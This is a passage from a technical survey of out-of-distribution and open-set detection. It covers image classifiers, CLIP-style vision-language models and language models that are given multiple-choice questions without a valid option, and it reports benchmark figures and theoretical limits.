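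Feature distances go back one more step. The Mahalanobis score uses the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features around those averages:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which known images vary little. The table compares the scores for the toy classifier, using ordinary distance instead of Mahalanobis distance. The class averages are (1, 1, 0) for cats, (1, 0, 0) for dogs and (0, 0, 1) for trucks.

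| Object | Confidence | Maximum logit | Negative energy | Distance to nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.13 | 0.00 |
| Cat mostly hidden by a curtain | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.59 | 0.60 |
| Fox | 0.83 | 3.6 | 3.79 | 0.20 |
| Aeroplane with two pointed fins | 0.98 | 4.0 | 4.02 | 1.41 |
| Plain aeroplane | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.85 |

A distance threshold of 0.7 accepts both cats and rejects both aeroplanes. No threshold on the other three scores can do this, because the finned aeroplane scores far higher than the hidden cat on all of them. But no score in the table separates the fox from the cats, because every score depends on the features, and the fox's features are closer to the average cat's than the hidden cat's are.

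### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to replace the softmax layer and give "unknown" its own probability. It relies on the whole pattern of logits. For example, a picture of a hammerhead shark should also raise the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not those for birds or baseballs.

For each class, the developer averages the logit vectors of the correctly labelled training pictures. The developer then measures how far each of those pictures lies from the class average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. For class $j$, the fitted curve $F_j(d)$ estimates the probability that a picture at distance $d$ is an outlier.

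For a new picture, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top $\alpha$ of them, usually ten. The class in rank $i$ keeps a share $\omega_i$ of its logit, and the rest goes to an extra logit for "unknown":

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i), \qquad \hat{\ell}_i = \omega_i\,\ell_i, \qquad \hat{\ell}_0 = \sum_i (1 - \omega_i)\,\ell_i$$

The algorithm printed in the paper has $1 - F_i$ in place of $F_i$, which would penalise typical pictures, but the paper's text describes the version above. OpenMax then applies a softmax to all the revised logits to get the final probabilities. It rejects the picture if the most probable class is "unknown" or has a probability below a second threshold.

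Suppose OpenMax revises all three classes for the finned aeroplane, whose logits are 4, 0 and −2. These are 2.24 from the average cat's logits of 4, 2 and −3. If the curve for cats gives an outlier probability of 0.9 at that distance, OpenMax reduces the "cat" logit to 40% of its value, or 1.6, and assigns the other 2.4 to "unknown". The final probabilities are 0.64 for "unknown" and 0.29 for "cat", so OpenMax rejects the aeroplane. The fox's logits are only 0.45 from the average cat's. If that is an ordinary distance for a cat, OpenMax still labels the fox "cat".

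Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 belonged to known classes, 15,000 came from 360 other categories, and 15,000 were fooling images made with Nguyen and colleagues' methods. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network did. A well-chosen threshold on the softmax provided 6,397 of that gain, and OpenMax added the other 3,450. The fooling images probably make OpenMax look more effective than it is, because the search that produced them raised one logit without adjusting those of related classes. Bendale and Boult also warn that OpenMax is unlikely to reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones.

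OpenMax has no clear advantage over plain confidence in recent comparisons. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an AUROC on near classes of 0.736 for OpenMax and 0.735 for confidence, but OpenMax has a worse FPR95 (88.8% against 81.9%). In *RankOOD* (2025), OpenMax has a worse FPR95 than confidence on near classes (63.5% against 54.8%) and a slightly better one on far classes (33.1% against 35.4%).

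### Whether better classifiers reject better

Vaze and colleagues argued in 2021 that accuracy on the known classes matters more than the choice of rejection method. They trained a small network in three ways on the standard open-set benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. Part of this correlation must come from differences in difficulty between the benchmarks, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unseen digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Comparing different networks on ImageNet avoids that problem. The correlation there was 0.88 for hard unseen classes and 0.63 for easy ones, and within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

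The stronger evidence comes from changing the training. Longer training, more varied distortions of the training pictures and softened target labels raised the AUROC of plain confidence on TinyImageNet from 0.577 to 0.827, and the maximum logit reached 0.830. The same changes raised the AUROC of ARPL+CS, a specialised method, from a published 0.782 to 0.825. Averaged over six benchmarks, ARPL+CS with these changes and the maximum logit performed almost identically. Much of the earlier progress attributed to special rejection methods may therefore have come from better training.

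Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A better classifier should be closer to the minimum of its loss, where it would be perfectly calibrated, so its low confidence should be a better sign of error. But that minimum concerns only known classes, so the explanation holds only if whatever lowers confidence on difficult images of known classes also lowers it on images of unknown classes.

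They built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to measure the effect of nearness. For birds, they compared how often each of 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, occurs in pictures of each species. This showed which held-out species most resemble a known one. They also graded cars and aircraft by attributes, and ImageNet classes by distance in the tree of word meanings. The table gives their results for the maximum logit.

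| Known classes | Accuracy | AUROC, easy unseen classes | AUROC, hard unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 86.2% | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| 98 car models | 97.1% | 0.940 | 0.822 |
| 50 aircraft variants | 91.7% | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.8% | 0.787 | 0.728 |

The car classifier makes about a third as many errors as the aircraft classifier but is no better at rejecting hard unseen classes. High accuracy on cars requires distinguishing the 98 known models from each other, which may not require the details that would distinguish a new model from them.

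Later evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared eight classifiers on an especially hard set of unseen images, using the best of 21 rejection scores for each classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy on known classes | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.1% | 69.2% |
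| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 89.1% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 91.5% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 90.1% | 64.4% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.92, or −0.71 without ResNet-50. EVA02-L makes 44% fewer errors on known classes than ResNet-50 but accepts only 19% fewer of the unseen images. ResNet-50 is the only one of the eight not pretrained on a larger collection, so the additional data may explain part of the difference. Two findings described earlier also count against a simple rule that higher accuracy means better rejection. Li and colleagues found that the relation weakened above about 75% accuracy, and in Chen and colleagues' aircraft experiment, stronger features raised accuracy while the classifier accepted more of its high-confidence unseen inputs.

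### Current results on near and far classes

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested 18 scores on three ImageNet classifiers. Their near images come from SSB-hard and the hand-checked NINCO. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes SSB-hard as 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet database. The far images are species from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied selection called OpenImage-O. The table gives the AUROC of six scores, with the near result first.

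| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.735 / 0.860 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.768 / 0.863 |
| Maximum logit | 0.683 / 0.835 | 0.765 / 0.896 | 0.757 / 0.848 |
| Energy | 0.624 / 0.790 | 0.759 / 0.895 | 0.732 / 0.813 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.790 / 0.927 | 0.554 / 0.741 | 0.752 / 0.915 |
| Mahalanobis with features of equal length | 0.799 / 0.933 | 0.747 / 0.951 | 0.789 / 0.937 |
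| ASH | 0.532 / 0.516 | 0.782 / 0.957 | 0.465 / 0.446 |

A score that works well on one network can be useless on another. ASH, which trims and rescales the features before computing an energy, was the best of the 18 scores on ResNet-50 but worse than guessing on Swin-T. The level of the logits also helps detect far classes in ResNet-50, where the maximum logit and energy beat confidence, but it is misleading in the two transformers. Confidence is seldom the best score, but its performance varies less between networks than that of the other scores.

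No score used alone exceeded an AUROC of about 0.80 on near classes, while the best results on far classes were between 0.93 and 0.96. Contamination lowers the near figures, because some test images contain objects that are among the classifier's labels. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* reports the two near sets separately for what appears to be the same ViT-B/16. A variant of the Mahalanobis score reached 0.873 on NINCO but only 0.729 on SSB-hard, and earlier checks found objects from the label list in about 42% of hard images like those in SSB-hard.

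Shin and Kim attribute the gap between near and far images to whether they activate the features of their predicted class. Far images mostly fail to, but near images activate them much as known images do, which agrees with the familiarity hypothesis. To find finer differences within each class, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set, and selected the 16 directions most active for each class. Their signal measures how far an image lies from the predicted class's typical position along those 16 directions, relative to how much known members of that class vary.

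Shin and Kim added this signal to each of the 18 scores on seven networks, the three in the table and four others, and the near AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. The gain disappeared when they used 16 random directions instead. A trained classifier therefore contains some information about near classes that the usual scores don't capture, and a developer can extract it without unseen examples. The amount seems modest, since the best near result on ViT-B/16 rose only from 0.801 to 0.815.

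Rozumnyi and colleagues report a wider range of difficulty for EVA02-L, choosing the best of the 21 scores separately for each test set.

| Unseen images | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because a developer can't choose the score after seeing the results. EVA02-L was also trained on labels from the larger ImageNet database, the source of both ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard, so many of those classes were not strictly unseen.

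The last test set consists of mistakes in ImageNet-1K itself. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 validation images to which an earlier re-labelling project had assigned no listed class. Two annotators examined each image using reverse image searches, a language model's description and the most similar listed classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They kept 655 images that clearly belonged to a class not on the list. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, originally labelled "electric ray". These images were collected in the same way as the images of listed classes, which largely removes covariate shift. But they are in the set because people had once mistaken them for a listed class, so 65% is better read as a rate for the hardest cases than as a typical one.

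### Uncertain labels, unusual features and new classes

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because it does not measure whether an input's class is new. Scores computed from logits measure whether the network is uncertain which listed label to assign, as it is when a photograph contains two listed objects. Feature distances measure whether an input's features are unusual, as they can be when an object from a known class is in a rare pose.

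The objection matters more because unusual features are not always a sign of novelty. To examine why the Mahalanobis score fails, Li and colleagues used the unseen images to choose which directions in feature space to include, which no developer could do. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. Much of the information was therefore in the features, but irrelevant directions obscured it. The useful directions also depended on the unseen images. Those that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on textures and iNaturalist, so a developer who doesn't know which images will appear can't know which directions to keep.

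The evidence from text is weaker because the model was right to accept the examples it was tested on. They came from a second collection, SNLI, which uses the same three labels, so they are a case of covariate shift. The model, a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another, accepted about 95% of them.

### Tests of the remedies

Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give them equal probabilities. Its loss is

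$$L = E_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\ln p_y\bigr] + \alpha\,E_{\text{out}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k\Bigr]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when

$$p_k = r(x)\,p(y = k \mid x, s) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Meinke and Hein use this mixture, with $r(x)$ in place of the probability that the object is on the list. The network thus learns to separate the known images from this particular set of outliers.

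Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and pictures from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. It detected unseen classes better on most test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Its accuracy fell on CIFAR-10, and by over 10 points under covariate shift, which was tested with blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and two other collections with the same classes. Both collections contain pictures from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to treat the style of ImageNet pictures as a sign of an outlier. That would not explain errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. The experiment used one small network and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ with other networks or outliers.

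Adding an "other" class to the label list seems more direct, since the classifier then has a correct answer for an unseen object. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It put bottles and cans in "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The network had only learned to separate keyboards and porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, not from everything else. This was an extreme test because "other" had only two example classes. A more varied set would cover more of the possible objects, though Bendale and Boult point out that no developer can train on all of them.

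Representing uncertainty about the network's weights did not solve the problem either. The Bayesian last layer described earlier gave results that approached those of an ordinary layer as the training data grew. Combining confidence with the Mahalanobis score helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Larger networks with more pretraining did better. With the maximum-logit threshold set to accept 95% of known images, ResNet-50 accepted 80% of the ImageNet-OOD images, whose classes are not among the labels, and the largest DINOv2 network accepted 45%. Li and colleagues emphasise the remaining error and the many informative features that still go unused. Even so, the improvement is larger than most gains from changing the score.

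### What an imperfect score is worth

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this criticism and still use the scores. Without a rejection rule, a closed-set classifier labels every object from an unseen class wrongly, so each such object that a rule rejects is an error avoided. In Bendale and Boult's test, a simple threshold on the softmax corrected thousands of decisions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also say in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection "works reasonably well in practice".

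Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how common unseen classes are and how harmful the errors are. Suppose a rejection rule accepts 95% of inputs from known classes and 45% of inputs from unseen ones. If 200 of 1,000 inputs are unseen, the rule prevents 110 errors and rejects 40 known inputs. If only 10 are unseen, it prevents five or six errors and rejects about 50 known inputs.

A dermatology classifier shows why the second case can still be worthwhile. It learns only the common skin conditions, because hospitals have too few pictures of the rare ones, so it gives a patient with a rare condition the name of a common one. Suppose one patient in 100 has an unlisted condition and rejection means referral to a specialist. With the rates above, the rule breaks even if a wrong label is ten times as bad as a referral. A missed cancer is far worse than that, but many rare conditions are less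 serious. Rare skin conditions also resemble common ones, so the rule would probably accept more of them. If it accepted 80%, a wrong label would have to be about 26 times as bad as a referral. Chen and colleagues point out a further danger in screening systems that refer only low-confidence cases, because a confident error never reaches anyone who could correct it.

Researchers can test whether a classifier rejects unfamiliar conditions by holding some rare ones out of training. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, trained a classifier on common conditions and gave it a separate rejection class for each of a number of rare ones. They then tested it on other rare conditions absent from its training data and report better detection than with their baseline methods. They also compared the systems by estimated clinical cost, which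 is closer to what a hospital needs than AUROC.

Their approach is a version of the "other" class that did badly with cups and skyscrapers. It has a better chance here because all the unseen inputs are pictures of skin, and the rare conditions used in training may resemble those that turn up later. Li and colleagues say that an added class can work if its examples share a common structure and represent the inputs the classifier will receive. They doubt that this is possible for a self-driving car, because each unfamiliar object may be different from the last.

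### What theory adds

A model of the known data seems to avoid the need for unseen examples, since it could reject whatever has a low probability. But by Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is unseen depends on a ratio:

$$p(\text{unseen} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{unseen})}{p(x)}$$

The training data contain no information about the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with known points from a bell curve centred at 0 and unseen points from a bell curve of the same width centred at 2. Scoring points by the correct model of the known data gives an AUROC of 0.855, because points far below 0 get the same scores as points equally far above it. A false model centred far to the left gives 0.921, the best possible value, because its score falls steadily from left to right. If the unseen points were centred at −2 instead, the false model's AUROC would be 0.079. A better model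 of the known data is therefore not always a better detector, and which model detects better depends on where the unseen points are.

The same gap underlies the impossibility results. Fang and colleagues (2022) studied whether out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs from outside the training distribution, is learnable in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense. A method meets this standard if, with enough training data, it very probably comes close to the best rule available to it, whatever the data distribution. As Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detection is not learnable in general unless the set of possible rules is restricted or some structure relates known and unseen inputs.

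In Nakjai and colleagues' overlapping clusters, the same training data fitted two settings, one in which the central point had a 0.55 chance of belonging to a known class and one in which it had a 0.009 chance. If wrongly accepting a point is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the classifier should accept the central point in the first setting and reject it in the second. More training data can't show which setting applies.

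Jaziri and colleagues prove a further limit on methods that reduce an input to a single score. If many different inputs share the same score, there are other distributions of inputs whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the known data, so no threshold on the score can separate them from it. For example, the toy classifier gives an ordinary cat and the fluffy toy cat on wheels identical probabilities, so no score based on those probabilities could tell a collection of such toys from a collection of such cats. The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but not that real unseen classes are among them, and the results on far classes show that many are not.

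The negative results depend on requiring a guarantee for every possible case. Fang and Li (2024) observe in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical settings. Garov and Chaudhuri replace uniform learnability, which requires one amount of training data to be enough for every distribution, with non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount depend on the distribution. In several cases, this change turns a negative result into a positive one, and they provide algorithms for the cases where detection is learnable. But a developer who doesn't know which unseen classes will occur may then be unable to tell in advance how much data is enough.

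## When the label list is written at test time

A developer has to retrain an ordinary image classifier to add "fox" to its labels. A vision-language model accepts whatever labels the user types in, and it was trained on so many captioned pictures that few everyday objects are new to it. The true class can still be missing, because the user can leave it off the list, and the model then outputs one of the labels that are on it.

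### A classifier built from label names

CLIP, the model that matches images to text, has one encoder for images and one for text. Training on pairs of images and captions makes the two vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions. To classify an image $z$, the text encoder first turns each label into a vector $t_k$, usually from a short sentence such as "This is a dog". The logits are then

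$$\ell_k = \kappa \cos(z, t_k)$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and a softmax over the supplied labels gives the probabilities. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier. The label vectors $t_k$ do the work of the class weights $w_k$, and from there on CLIP is a closed-set classifier.

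Suppose $\kappa$ is 100 and a picture of a fox has the cosines in the table.

| Label | Cosine | Probability with "fox" on the list | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.30 | 0.997 | – |
| Dog | 0.24 | 0.0025 | 0.88 |
| Cat | 0.22 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
| Truck | 0.15 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Deleting "fox" divides every other probability by $1 - 0.997$, so "dog" rises from about 0.0025 to 0.88. Under the conditional reading of the softmax, 0.88 is the probability of "dog" given that the answer is dog, cat or truck.

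### Off the list or absent from training

The 2013 definition of open-set recognition turned on which classes a model had trained on. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, replace it with one that turns on the query set, meaning the labels supplied at test time. For an ordinary classifier the two definitions nearly coincide, because the training labels are the list. For CLIP they come apart:

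| | Label on the list | Label not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Object common in pretraining | A dog, with "dog" among the labels | A fox, with only "cat", "dog" and "truck" |
| Object absent from pretraining | A newly invented gadget whose name the user types in | The same gadget, without its name |

Only the gadget in the bottom right cell is an unseen class in the sense used so far. The fox is missing only from the label list, so adding its name to the list solves the problem. Adding the gadget's name may not help, because the model has never learned which pictures go with that word. In practice it is hard to tell the two cases apart, because few users can search the pretraining data.

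The fox example also shows that a classifier can confidently label an image "dog" even when it can recognize a fox. The same image vector gets 0.88 for "dog" when "fox" is missing from the label list and 0.997 for "fox" when it is included.

### Taking away the right label

Miller and colleagues ran each of the 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images through six models twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the correct label removed. Every answer in the second run counts as an error, so the test is whether the models give those answers lower confidence than the correct answers from the first run. The last column of the table follows from the number of correct answers and the precision that Miller and colleagues report at the 95% threshold.

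| Model | Accuracy with all labels | AUROC of confidence | Errors accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 0.797 | 69% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 0.790 | 71% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 0.810 | 67% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 0.810 | 66% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 0.828 | 65% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 0.839 | 62% |

These rates are close to the average FPR95 of 66.5% that Li and colleagues measured for the confidence of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, although the tests differ. A user who wanted 95% of the accepted labels to be right would have to throw away nearly nine in ten correct answers, even with the best model and score.

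The test is hard because the image vector is identical in both runs and only its relation to the label list changes, so the distance from an image's features to those of known images can't be used to distinguish them. The raw cosine did worse than the softmax for all five models on which Miller and colleagues compared them (0.722 against 0.797 for CLIP), even though it measures how well the top label fits in absolute terms, which the softmax discards. Perhaps some images have higher cosines with every label.

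Some of the answers counted as errors are probably correct, because many ImageNet pictures contain several listed objects, and removing the label of one leaves the others on the list. ImageNet also has many dog breeds, so for a large share of the images, the missing class is similar to one still on the list.

A stronger CLIP model does better on unlisted objects from other collections. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that the maximum logit reached an average AUROC of 0.897 on six such collections, with an FPR95 of 45.2%. On the hand-checked NINCO images, the AUROC was 0.840 and the FPR95 was 58.0%.

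### Padding the list

Since the list is easy to extend, a user can add labels meant only to attract unlisted objects. Miller and colleagues tried meaningless strings such as "braxl", and counted an image as rejected if one of them scored highest. Adding 2,500 strings changed the six models' results as follows.

| Model | Errors removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30% | 8% |
| ALIGN | 25% | 6% |
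| CoCa | 31% | 8% |
| SigLIP | 48% | 9% |
| ImageBind | 54% | 11% |
| LanguageBind | 58% | 12% |

The strings work like a threshold that varies from image to image, because a real label has to fit the image better than any of the 2,500 strings. For CLIP and ALIGN, they mostly removed errors that already had low confidence, which an ordinary threshold would also have caught. For ImageBind, they also removed some confident errors. Using random vectors instead of strings had less predictable effects. The vectors left CoCa almost unchanged, but 2,500 of them cut SigLIP's accuracy from 75.7% to 21.1%.

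Open-vocabulary object detectors, which find and label each object in a picture, usually have a built-in "background" vector that serves the same purpose. All seven that Miller and colleagues tested still gave listed labels to objects that were not on the list. At the threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at most about one in five accepted detections was correct.

Miller and colleagues added more and more words related to the ImageNet classes to the label list, choosing words that shared a grandparent with a listed class in the tree of word meanings but not a parent. Accuracy fell, and so did the separation between correct answers and errors. None of the added words was the right name for any test image, so the experiment measured the harm of a long list but not its benefit. A real user who listed every noun in the dictionary would sometimes add the right name too.

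Negative labels are a more selective form of padding. Software picks thousands of words that are unlike the listed classes and adds them to the list. *NegRefine* (2025) describes the general task as scoring an image from the label names alone, with no training pictures. A typical score is the share of probability that the $K$ listed labels keep against $L$ negative ones:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\ell_k} + \sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{\ell_{K+j}}}$$

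*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version that splits the negative labels into random groups. In the fox example, a single negative label "coyote" with a cosine of 0.27 would reduce the combined share of "dog", "cat" and "truck" to 0.05. The user doesn't have to think of foxes if the list includes something closer to a fox than a dog is. However, a negative label such as "puppy" would take probability away from real dogs.

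Adding "none of the above" to the label list does not help with CLIP, because its text encoder processes each label separately and gives the phrase the same vector whatever the other labels are. A language model processes the question and all the options together, so it can in principle compare the phrase with the other options.

### Questions without a correct option

In a multiple-choice test, a language model gets a new list of labels with every question. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions that originally had ten options. They had already discarded 119 others, some because the answer key was wrong and some because a second option was also right, such as 15:60 and 1:04 for the same ratio. The prompt told the models to answer "ABSTAIN" if no option was correct. A wrong choice lost one point, abstaining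 scored zero, and a correct choice would have earned four.

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Wrong option chosen after removal | Same, on questions solved three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
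| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column matters most, because a model that never knew the answer can't be expected to notice that it is missing. Even in that column, every model chose a wrong option at least 8% of the time. Qwen3-8B's figure is less certain than the others, since nearly a quarter of its responses were incomplete or had no readable answer. The OpenAI reasoning models and both Gemini models ran at a low reasoning setting, and a higher setting might reduce their rates.

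The error rate may also be lower in mathematics than in other subjects. On 340 questions from many subjects, each with only three options left after the correct one was removed, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time. Kim and Jung caution that the two question sets differ in too many ways to compare directly.

### Obeying the format and noticing the gap

A model may choose a wrong answer because the instructions permit no other, just as a softmax permits only the listed labels, or because it fails to detect that nothing fits. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these causes in *Wait, that's not an option*, using sums so easy that inability to add could be ruled out. One prompt asked for 0 + 0, offered only 1 and 4, and told the model to respond with just A or B. A response counted as a success if it pointed out the problem or gave the true answer anyway.

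Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.1% of the time without a hint, and 99% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the answer might not be among the options. It could therefore detect that the right answer was missing, and its choices without the hint are best explained as following the format. GPT-4o stayed at 0.9% even with the hint, though it solved every sum when the right answer was listed. Góral and colleagues found large differences between these 2024 models. Llama 3.1-405B, for instance, succeeded 42.5% of the time without a hint.

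In another variant, the options were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still always picked one. A model that can add is unlikely to mistake "chair" for a sum, so this too looks like compliance. That is appropriate when a user insists on A or B, but it is a problem when a program reads only the letter, because the letter doesn't show that both options were wrong.

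Kim and Jung's prompt allowed and even recommended abstention, so the format can't explain their results. In one response, GPT-5-mini correctly calculated the sum of a series as 1.58198, didn't find it on the list, and chose 1.618 as the closest option. In another, it worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was missing, then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that 6 must be the intended choice. Both times, the model noticed that its answer was missing and tried to correct the question rather than reject the list. Students do this in exams, where a misprint is more likely than a question with no answer.

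The wording of the prompt affects how often a model chooses a wrong option when the correct one is missing. When Kim and Jung gave Gemini-3.0-Flash only the scoring rule, it chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 9.1% when the prompt also said that every option might be wrong. Telling it "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" did not improve on the scoring rule alone, and its rate was 32.5%. That makes sense if the model is sure of its calculation and unsure only about whether the list contains the answer.

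Changing the penalty for a wrong choice had almost no effect. GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices on solved questions stayed at about 13%. With four points for a correct choice, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds one in nine at a penalty of 0.5, and one in three at a penalty of 2. A model that maximized its expected score should therefore have abstained more as the penalty rose.

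### "None of the above"

An explicit "none of the above" option lets a model reject every label, but models often fail to choose it when it is correct. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on questions from MMLU, a collection of exams in 57 subjects. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions and 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. When it replaced a wrong option, accuracy was 67.4%, so the phrase itself explains little of the drop.

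Tam and colleagues found the smallest losses in mathematics and the largest in subjects such as business ethics. Their explanation is that a model can calculate a sum and then look for the result among the options, whereas an ethics question requires it to compare the options. Comparison finds the best option on the list but, like a softmax, gives no standard for rejecting it.

Another explanation, from *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), is that models may recognise a correct option from similar text in training, and replacing that option with "none of the others" removes the familiar words. The phrase is also usually a wrong option in real exams, which would teach a model to avoid it. Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 57% of its original value. The drop was smaller, at 50%, on a private set of exam questions that the models are unlikely to have trained on,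 as memorisation would predict. A low score on such a test can therefore reflect a learned tendency to avoid one phrase as well as a failure to notice that none of the other options is correct.

A missing correct choice is also harder to detect when the wrong choices resemble it, as with near and far classes. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested several models on lists with no correct choice. When the choices were drawn at random from the rest of the dataset, the models selected "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. With the question's own wrong choices, they did so 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, but only 7% to 37% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When "none of the above" was not offered, mean confidence in a wrong choice ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and dataset.

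Models that process pictures seem to be worse at this. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models answered questions about videos with nearly the same confidence whether or not the correct option was present, and they mostly gave "none of the above" a probability near zero. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) comes closest to the case of a fox when the only labels are cat and dog, with questions about bird species and dog breeds. When the options contained no class names and "none of the above" was the only valid one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 3.2% of the time for birds and 3.8% for dogs, while InternVL2.5-8B chose it 17.7% and 33.5% of the time. Both models are small by current standards.

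Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong responses to questions with a "none of the above" option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the gain therefore came from choosing the phrase more readily, much as a lower rejection threshold makes a classifier reject more inputs. An image classifier with a trained "other" class has to learn from examples what lies outside its list, while Llama learned a phrase that it can apply to any list.

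Reasoning before answering usually helps. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 68 medical questions modified so that "none of the other answers" was correct, which a clinician confirmed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 63 of the original questions correctly and 57 of the modified ones, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29. The sample is small, and all the models wrote out their reasoning, so the difference comes from how they were built rather than from the prompt. In Kim and Jung's experiment, asking for written reasoning lowered Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rate of wrong choices from 81.6% to 16.2%. It also raised accuracy on the original questions from 55.4% to 96.5%, so much of the benefit came from the model finding the right answer more often. GPT-5-mini, which reasons internally either way, hardly changed.

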